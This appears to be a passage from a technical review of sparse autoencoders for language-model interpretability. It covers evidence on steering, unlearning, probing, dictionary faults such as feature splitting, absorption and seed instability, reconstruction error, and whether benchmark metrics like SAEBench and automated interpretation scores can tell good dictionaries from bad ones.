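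This is good evidence that some SAE latents steer well and that AxBench's way of choosing latents made SAEs look worse than they can be. But AxBench measures how well each method can steer towards a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the concepts that SAEs were most likely to steer well and tested those. A researcher who needs to steer towards one particular concept may find that it isn't among the best 50. Their procedure also needs a large labelled dataset, so it loses some of the advantage of an unsupervised method.

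Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. They write that AxBench used a single strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues say they chose one for each concept, so this choice probably explains little of the improvement.

### Forgetting and switching languages

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) by fixing the strengths of latents related to biological weapons. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this worked less well than the baselines.

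A fixed change like this can also affect how the model handles harmless texts that activate the same latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe later methods that first decide whether an input is relevant, or that use SAE latents to guide permanent changes to the model's weights. They warn that these methods can be compared properly only if they target the same knowledge and the resulting models undergo the same tests of other abilities and the same attempts to reteach that knowledge. Without such controls, it's unclear how much of any gain comes from the SAE.

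*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. A method's score is the harmonic mean of how often its answers are in the right language and how relevant they are, both expressed as percentages.

The benchmark tested almost the same method with and without an SAE. The version without one subtracted the average activation on source-language text from the average on target-language text, and added the resulting direction while the model was answering. It scored 84.5 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The SAE version calculated the difference between average latent strengths instead, used the SAE's decoder to turn it back into a change in the activation, and scored 42.3. Ordinary prompting scored about 67, and a direction from a linear probe scored only 48.6.

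The gap is large, but the SAE's latents may not be the cause. Trained SAEs were available for only five of the model's layers, so the best SAE result came from layer 25 and the best direct result from layer 20. The SAEs may also have been trained on too little text in some of the languages. They scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 6.2 for Swahili. The second model in the study had no public SAEs, so the comparison covers only one model.

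The paper is also inconsistent about the settings. It says that SAE steering worked best at a strength of 15, but lists 5 as the strength used for the main results. Both methods are listed with a strength of 5, but that doesn't necessarily mean they changed the activation by the same amount. In the SAE version, 5 is the size of the change in latent strengths, and the resulting change in the activation depends on how much the latents' directions overlap. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the comparison favours the direct method as a whole but can't show whether the SAE is the reason.

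### Narrow successes

Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a model from using regular expressions, which are compact formulas for matching patterns in text, when it wrote code. Suppressing SAE latents did this better than the baselines when labelled examples were scarce. This counts in favour of SAEs because the task is a practical one. But regular expressions look distinctive, and Smith and colleagues suggest that SAEs can probably capture such a simple concept easily. The result therefore doesn't tell us much about how well SAEs capture concepts like deception or harmful intent.

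*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SHIFT for removing bias from a classifier. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in its training data profession and gender matched perfectly, so it could rely on gender instead. With SHIFT, a person looks through the latents the classifier depends on and removes those related to gender. The classifier then does better on biographies where profession and gender no longer match, without anyone having to collect unbiased training data.

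*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the Bias in Bios task is too simple to validate SHIFT. It reports that after gender-related words were deleted from the biographies, a probe trained on the model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data. A probe trained on unbiased data reached 89%.

These figures show that removing gender bias in this task doesn't require an SAE. They don't show that deleting words beats SHIFT, because they come from a single run on a different model from the one Marks and colleagues used. The comparison also can't measure one advantage of SHIFT, which is that a researcher looking through the latents might discover that gender is the problem. To delete the right words, a researcher has to know that already.

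The same advantage appears in dataset debugging, where SAEs have done best. Kantamneni and colleagues add two good examples to DeepMind's question-mark latent. One concerns CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences that people have labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was often active on sentences labelled grammatical, and many of these contained mistakes. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict differed from the label in 25% of cases.

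The other example is a dataset for distinguishing human writing from text by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mostly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found both problems with logistic regression. They found the first by checking the sentences it flagged as mislabelled, and the second by running it on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, where it was most active on punctuation. SAEs were therefore convenient but not necessary. Their latents already had descriptions on Neuronpedia, and a dataset with several flaws may have a separate latent for each, while a linear probe combines the flaws into a single direction. Measuring how much work this saves would require a timed comparison.

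### Whether probing is a fair test

Defenders of SAEs can object that these tests measure how well an unsupervised method finds concepts that people chose in advance, such as harmful intent or front-page headlines. This objection is partly valid for the AxBench results based on descriptions, because the competing methods had labelled examples and the SAEs did not. It is less valid for the probing studies, where researchers used the same labels to choose latents and train the SAE probes as for the baselines.

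A more serious problem is that even a perfect SAE might do worse than a linear probe. Suppose a model has no single feature for harmful intent but represents 200 properties that are each slightly related to it. A perfect SAE would have a latent for each property. A sparse probe limited to 16 latents would leave out most of them, whereas a linear probe could combine them all. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues became less sure that an ideal SAE should do better on shifted data.

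Some results don't fit this defence. A perfect SAE would reconstruct its input exactly, so a linear probe would do as well on the reconstructions as on the original activations. In DeepMind's test, the probe on reconstructions did noticeably worse on shifted data, which means the SAEs had lost useful information or made it harder to read. A latent also matched the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but failed in French, and that phrase is not a vague human concept that a model might divide into hundreds of properties.

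The reason the SAE did worse also matters little to someone who wants to monitor a model. If harmful intent is spread over hundreds of latents, a short list of them won't detect it reliably, even if each one corresponds to a real feature. A person who knows what to detect and can collect labelled examples should therefore start with a linear probe. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the same advice, and suggest trying simple activation directions for steering before training an SAE.

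The tests provide much less evidence about using SAEs to search for something nobody has thought to label. But such a search still depends on latents that activate when they should and roughly accurate descriptions of them, and the French and AxBench results give reasons to doubt both.

It also remains unclear how much of the SAEs' poor performance comes from the dictionaries and how much from the way researchers use them. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment to help separate the two. Researchers would test several dictionaries with the same rules for choosing latents and the same steering methods, then compare the results with those of linear probes and direct steering given the same labels and amount of tuning. If better selection rules helped every dictionary about equally, the way researchers choose latents would be an important part of the problem. If SAEs still lost with the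 best rules, the dictionaries would be a more likely cause.

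## Faults found in the learned dictionaries

Some of the poor results in these comparisons may come from faults in the dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues had already described one, feature splitting, in 2023, and later studies found others in SAEs of different designs and sizes. Some of these faults follow directly from rewarding sparsity, and a larger dictionary can make them worse.

### Splitting

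The San Francisco latent in Claude 3 Sonnet split into eleven latents in the largest dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64 text split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case in a Gemma Scope SAE, where one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L".

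Feature splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the pieces. Chanin and colleagues looked for the pieces by training a probe on the single best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as another piece. They found more splits in sparser SAEs.

Sometimes the general latent disappears altogether. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a large dictionary with latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation marks in general, even though the model may use the general category. The reconstruction can still contain that information, because the direction of each narrow latent includes the general direction, but someone reading the list of latents would not see the general category.

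### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and looks reliable, as in the earlier example of a latent for female names that stayed inactive on "Lily". Chanin and colleagues studied absorption with first letters, where they could easily check the right answer.

In one Gemma Scope SAE, from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter from the activation. Instead, a latent for variants of "short" was active. Its direction overlapped with the probe's S direction about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as strong on "short" as the first latent was when active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

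The team then set the "short" latent to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they removed the S direction from the latent beforehand, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that would normally be labelled "short".

The arithmetic shows why training produces this. Let f₁ be the feature "starts with S" and f₂ the feature "short", with perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation is f₁ on other S words and f₁ + f₂ on "short". An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs "short" with both latents at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ.

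The SAE can lower the penalty by pointing the second latent along f₁ + f₂, scaled to length 1. At strength √2, this latent reconstructs "short" by itself. The first latent's encoder subtracts the "short" signal by using the weights f₁ − f₂, so its value is 1 on other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty on "short" falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. A design that counts active latents also rewards this change, because "short" now needs one latent instead of two.

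Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is, the expected sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda\,[\,p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}\,]$$

The value 2 − δ falls as δ rises, and the reconstruction is perfect at every δ. The proof lets the second direction grow longer than 1. If its length is kept at 1, the value becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, as δ rises from 0 to 1.

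This fault can occur even when the two features are imperfectly linked. In an artificial dataset where the specific feature came with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent's strength dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted it, since their measure counted only cases where the general latents were completely inactive and a single other latent dominated. The measure also stopped working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model had moved the letter information to another token. First letters are a rather special test, and these results don't show how often latents for concepts such as deception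 have similar gaps. But the argument applies wherever one feature implies another, which must be common in language.

### Different latents from the same data

A list of a model's features shouldn't depend on an SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that determines those weights.

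Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first matched them between SAEs. They found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained from different random seeds on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Training more SAEs on the Pythia layer slowly raised the share of latents with a counterpart in another SAE, but with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

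The unmatched latents had lower automated interpretation scores on average, but many scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run can evidently miss latents that people would find meaningful.

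These percentages depend on the settings. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced it. On GPT-2, L1 and Gated SAEs agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs had found that over 90% of latents recurred. Two SAEs can also cover the same topic with few matching latents, for example if one divides it by language and the other by subtopic, so the 30% figure doesn't mean that the two SAEs disagreed about 70% of the content. Still, the drop in overlap with size is evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries will converge on a single list.

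Comparing SAEs within Gemma Scope could easily hide how much their latents depend on the random seed. DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers probably depended on this shared seed.

### No dictionary size gives the right list

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether finding the right dictionary size would be enough to solve the problem. They called a set of units canonical if it was unique, complete and atomic (its units could not be broken into smaller ones).

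"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a technique it called stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked; if it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and is now adding it twice. Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so the paper used cosine similarity as a guide. On GPT-2 small, latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error.

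By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were missing from a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the missing latents responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the larger SAE. When it was inactive, the errors were closer, at 2.70 and 2.23.

Choosing the largest dictionary doesn't solve this, because larger dictionaries have more latents that combine several concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE can learn six latents and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one for the blue square. This makes its code sparser, but leaves it with no latent for blue alone.

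Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents that a similarly small SAE learns directly from GPT-2.

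The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of each latent unexplained by its parts. A model could also have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with the one for scientists. Leask and colleagues tested only two language models and none of the largest SAEs, and they weren't sure that canonical units exist. But nobody has found a dictionary size that avoids both problems.

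### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction error contains whatever the SAE has not learned. An inventory of features would be more credible if this error were random noise, and Gao and colleagues suggested that noise might explain part of it.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error e = x − x̂ for each activation x in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. They used 150,000 activations to fit a linear map that predicts e from x, and tested it on about 97,000 others. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar prediction of the error's squared length was more accurate, at 70% to 95%. Shrinkage explained only part of this. They concluded that there were probably large groups of directions that the SAEs had mostly failed to learn.

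Larger SAEs also performed poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. As dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, total error fell, but the part that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers that the team studied most closely. Engels and colleagues called this part nonlinear error.

They then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. This suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could pick up. Nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions, since restoring either part improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

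Engels and colleagues replaced the single-pass encoder with a slower one that searched for a good code for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Using the outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the model worked better, but these outputs predicted at most about 10% of the total error.

Nonlinear error stays constant as existing SAEs get larger, but this trend might not continue in much larger ones. If it does, even a very large dictionary will miss part of what the model represents.

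### Features that aren't single directions

Some features may not fit the format of an SAE. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argues that a feature can need two or more dimensions. A feature counts as multidimensional only if no rotation and shift can separate it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be independent, and would then be two ordinary features.

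In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. Experiments that changed these activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B provided evidence that the models use the circles when they count forward through days or months.

An SAE could represent a circle with latents along two perpendicular axes, but a point on the circle halfway between the axes would need two latents at strength 0.71, or 1.41 in total. A single latent pointing at that point would need a strength of only 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours many latents spread around the circle, and nothing in the resulting list of latents shows that they belong together.

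The exact shape of the weekday feature is still in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) takes tens of thousands of ordinary passages ending in a weekday and swaps in each of the other days, which helps distinguish movement around the circle from shifts caused by the preceding text. Whatever the shape, the original discovery supports using SAEs as exploratory tools. The dictionary had broken the feature into pieces, but the team still found the circles by grouping latents with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed.

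### Repairs

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known repair for absorption. They greatly reduced it on Gemma 2 2B, though reconstruction was slightly worse and training took longer. Bussmann and colleagues also tested them on artificial data in which specific features always came with general ones. An ordinary SAE's general latents turned off when the specific ones were active, whereas the Matryoshka SAE kept its general latents on and recovered the true directions with little overlap. On Gemma, its latents also overlapped less with one another, which suggests that fewer of them were combinations like "blue square".

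For most practical purposes, the nested groups seem well worth their drawbacks. They also show that absorption isn't inevitable in a sparse dictionary, although they remove only part of the incentive for it, since two specific latents in the same group can still absorb a general one.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce the remaining absorption by changing the training text. They replaced 30% of tokens at random with "..." before running the language model, to break up words that often occur together. On a scale where higher scores mean less absorption, masking raised the score of a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B from 90.8 to 94.6 with 20 active latents, but lowered it slightly with 80 or 160. For Pythia-160M, the score with 20 active latents rose from 86.1 to 88.5, while explained variance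 fell from 72.2% to 71.3%.

Masking also improved probes on the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, by 1.5 percentage points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma, but probes on the original activations were still better. The paper gives no range across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to trust, especially since SAEs vary so much with the seed.

Instability has proved harder to fix. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Matryoshka training doesn't solve it. L1 and Gated SAEs may be more consistent than TopK SAEs, and longer training helps, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Paulo and Belrose cite work that improved TopK SAEs by training two from different seeds and pushing them to agree.

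Agreement between runs would make an SAE more convenient to use, but it would not show that the latents are right. Lamsiyah and colleagues make this point about the meaning of recurring latents. For example, training encourages absorption in every run, so two SAEs could easily learn the same "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on "short".

### Whether a useful map has to be the only correct one

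Many researchers have lowered their expectations in response to these results. Paulo and Belrose say that an SAE's latents are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Two dictionaries for the same model can show different things without either being wrong.

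This is a good defence of exploration, but accepting it means giving up on listing every feature. If two training runs produce different lists, the absence of a deception latent from one of them is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. Splitting may have scattered the feature over many latents, absorption may have left gaps in the obvious one, and some of the feature may be in the reconstruction error. An auditor who wants to rule something out has to address all of these possibilities.

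A researcher looking for leads can tolerate much more of these faults. A latent that appears in only one training run can still point to a real problem in a dataset, and she can check it by other means. She will miss some leads that another run would have produced, but she can train a second SAE if the search is important enough. Splitting mostly means she has to look at several related latents instead of one.

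Absorption hurts exploration more directly because it makes a latent's description wrong in ways that its strongest examples don't reveal. A researcher studying why a model mishandles certain requests might see that a latent labelled "medical advice" is inactive on them. She may conclude that the model didn't represent the requests as medical, when a narrower latent for a particular drug was carrying that information. The reconstruction error can also mislead her if it contains the cause of the behaviour and the active latents suggest a plausible alternative. She can measure the size of that error on those requests, but to find an absorbed feature she must already suspect it or have a labelled probe for comparison.

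## Whether the standard measures could tell a good dictionary from a bad one

A dictionary with gaps and unstable latents can still score well on the measures researchers use to compare SAEs. The main measures are reconstruction, automated interpretation scores and the tests in SAEBench. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers checked these measures on deliberately randomized models and SAEs, and on artificial data whose true features they knew.

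### How automated scoring works

Automated interpretation tests differ in what a model has to predict from a latent's description. Cunningham and colleagues had the model predict how strongly the latent activates, which takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less computation and need only yes-or-no answers. In "detection", the model picks out the passages that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", the model is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens.

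Korznikov and colleagues used a typical yes-or-no version of this test. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy then used the description to judge whether each of 100 other passages activated the latent. Of these, 50 did, at various strengths, and 50 were random passages that didn't. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

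Random passages make this test rather easy. Suppose a latent is active only on French legal documents but is described as "French text". Few random passages are in French, so the model will get nearly all of them right, and the description will score well despite being much too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore consider a description well supported only if researchers have also tested it on difficult negatives (here, French text that isn't legal) and checked that it doesn't fit similar latents equally well.

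### Averages that hide frequent latents

Researchers usually score a random sample of latents and report the average. Smith and colleagues pointed out that this gives a latent active on half of all tokens the same weight as one active on one token in a million.

Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 latents that are each active on one token in 10,000 and score 0.9. It also has 100 unreadable latents that are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The ordinary average score is 0.89. But about 51 latents are active on a typical token, and 50 of those are unreadable. If each latent is weighted by how often it is active, the average falls to 0.12. Smith and colleagues recommended reporting both averages.

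The L0 penalty in JumpReLU SAEs does little to prevent such latents. It adds up how often the latents are active, so one latent that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 that are each active on one token in 1,000. DeepMind's team tried adding a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. This removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

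The choice of average affected how the designs compared. The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, with Gated and TopK SAEs slightly ahead. On the weighted averages, nearly all designs scored lower as L0 rose, and the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

A higher weighted score may still not mean a better dictionary. The team warned that the new penalty might split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to read. A reader of their post added that some frequent latents might belong to genuine features with several dimensions. Splitting those could raise the score while making the dictionary a worse match for the model. A team member replied that something like this was plausible, and that they had shared the idea for others to try rather than as a proven improvement.

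### SAEs trained on random models

If automated scores measure what a model has learned, they should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each model and on three random versions of it. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, so even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors.

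Llama-3.1-70B described 100 latents from each SAE and performed the fuzzing test. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC curves of the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Several measures of reconstruction quality were also far closer between the trained and random models than between either and the control. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding of a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models.

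A random network can produce readable latents because it still gives different words different vectors. If the word "Paris" always produces similar activations, an SAE can learn a latent for it, and a language model can describe that latent accurately even though the random network has learned nothing about Paris.

Heap and colleagues found support for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while latents in the random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. The interpretation scores had not shown this difference. However, the measure does not show how meaningful a latent is, since latents in the control were also spread over many tokens.

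The paper was earlier titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The later title emphasizes the metrics, which is closer to what the experiment shows. Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs learn something extra from trained models. They tested only one family of models, on one text dataset, and used one model to write the descriptions. They also cite work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because many concepts already occur sparsely in the text, so a random network has sparse structure to pass on.

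### Artificial data with known features

Random models can't show whether an SAE has found the right features, because nobody knows what those are in the trained model either. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Here f_i is a feature's direction, b_i is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength. An average of 20 features were present at once. The team gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which were the right settings, but no one can guarantee the right settings on a real model.

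When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. They recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. An SAE can reconstruct well while missing most features because, with the frequencies used here, the most common 8% account for more than half of all feature activity. Ignoring a feature that almost never appears barely affects reconstruction, but a safety auditor may be looking for a rare feature.

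The features in this data occurred independently of one another, unlike features in language. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. But results on artificial data can depend heavily on details of how researchers generate it. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained SAEs on the same information in two forms that differed only in how much they stretched each direction. When the data had been generated in the first form, SAEs trained on that form matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.50 for SAEs trained on the second. When the data had been generated in the second form, the averages were 0.48 for SAEs trained on the first form and 0.84 for those trained on the second. A low recovery rate on one artificial dataset is therefore weak evidence about how much an SAE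 recovers from a language model.

TopK's lead didn't carry over to real activations in the next experiment, either.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training they restricted. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, so the SAE can learn only when to use them. A soft-frozen decoder can change each direction, but its cosine similarity to the random starting direction must stay at least 0.8. With a frozen encoder, the weights that largely determine which inputs activate each latent stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

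One of the tests, causal editing, uses a benchmark called RAVEL. To change the country a model associates with Paris, for example, researchers replace some latents' strengths on the word "Paris" with their strengths on "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others unchanged.

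These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares scores of 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, 0.73 and 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretation. These figures make the frozen SAEs look stronger than any one of them was, because they combine results from different SAEs. The probing result comes from the frozen-decoder SAE, which did much worse at editing, and the editing result comes from the soft-frozen SAE, which did worse at probing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had interpretation scores above 0.7.

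The team compared a fully trained SAE with a frozen one 30 times, across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Training helped, but much less than one would expect if the scores mainly reflected how well an SAE had learned the model's features.

The editing test seems to have been especially uninformative outside layer 12. At the other two sites, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first part of the score and fully satisfy the second. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained version.

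### The SAEBench audit

Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench covered six of its measures, including automated interpretation, causal editing and two versions of sparse probing. The other two were less familiar:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) builds on SHIFT. It trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender, then sets the latents most associated with the unwanted concept to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears.
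- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes. It sets the latents that matter most to one probe to zero and checks whether that probe gets worse while the others stay the same.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed of the test. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each can reliably separate them:

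$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and t accounts for estimating s from only five runs. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretation and 0.035 for the original probing test with one latent. It was 0.083 for TPP at one common setting, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

Next, he tested SAEs repeatedly during training. A sensible measure should generally rise as an SAE learns, but SCR and TPP scores computed by removing 500 latents fell, as if training had made the SAEs worse. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents.

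The third test used SynthSAEBench, a source of artificial activations that Chanin had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It has 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in trees so that a specific feature can be present only if a more general one is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data and checked whether those that matched the true features better also scored better. He also scored a perfect SAE, built from the 4,096 most common true features. At its standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation with the quality of the match was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP's correlation was about zero at its standard setting. Chanin advises against using either measure.

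The most reliable measure was sae-probes, the newer version of sparse probing, which uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. With one latent, a difference of only 0.004 was enough to be reliable. On the artificial data, Chanin could test only a simpler form of sparse probing. It tracked the true features reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.70 for single features and one latent. With 16 latents, the test was too easy to distinguish a mediocre SAE from a good one, because accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE even though the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretation and causal editing need real text or a real model, so Chanin couldn't check them on the artificial data.

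### Why small design gains may be noise

New designs usually improve on older ones by small amounts, so Chanin also tested whether the measures could tell similar SAEs apart. He trained Matryoshka SAEs with one, two, three or four nested groups, each three times with different random seeds. Only seven of the 34 scores he examined distinguished the four variants better than chance. Four of those measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes and one from causal editing. On several others, including the standard settings of SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best in each set of training runs.

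The four variants may have been about equally good in the ways that matter, in which case the measures' failure to agree on a winner isn't a flaw. But a researcher who trained each variant once would still see one score highest and might reasonably publish it as an improvement. Others could then build on that variant and repeat the mistake. Using several measures wouldn't necessarily help. Their rankings agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different (an average correlation of 0.44), but hardly at all for these similar ones (0.08).

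Some reported improvements may still be real. Chanin left out the absorption rate, on which Bussmann and colleagues had reported a very large improvement for Matryoshka SAEs. The results most in doubt are gains of a few hundredths on a general measure from a single training run.

### What the random baselines count against

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs, and they reject the inference from the random baselines that SAEs find nothing real. Training still shaped at least half of each frozen SAE, so these SAEs were not purely random. An SAE with a frozen decoder can learn when each latent should be active, which is what the interpretation and probing tests depend on.

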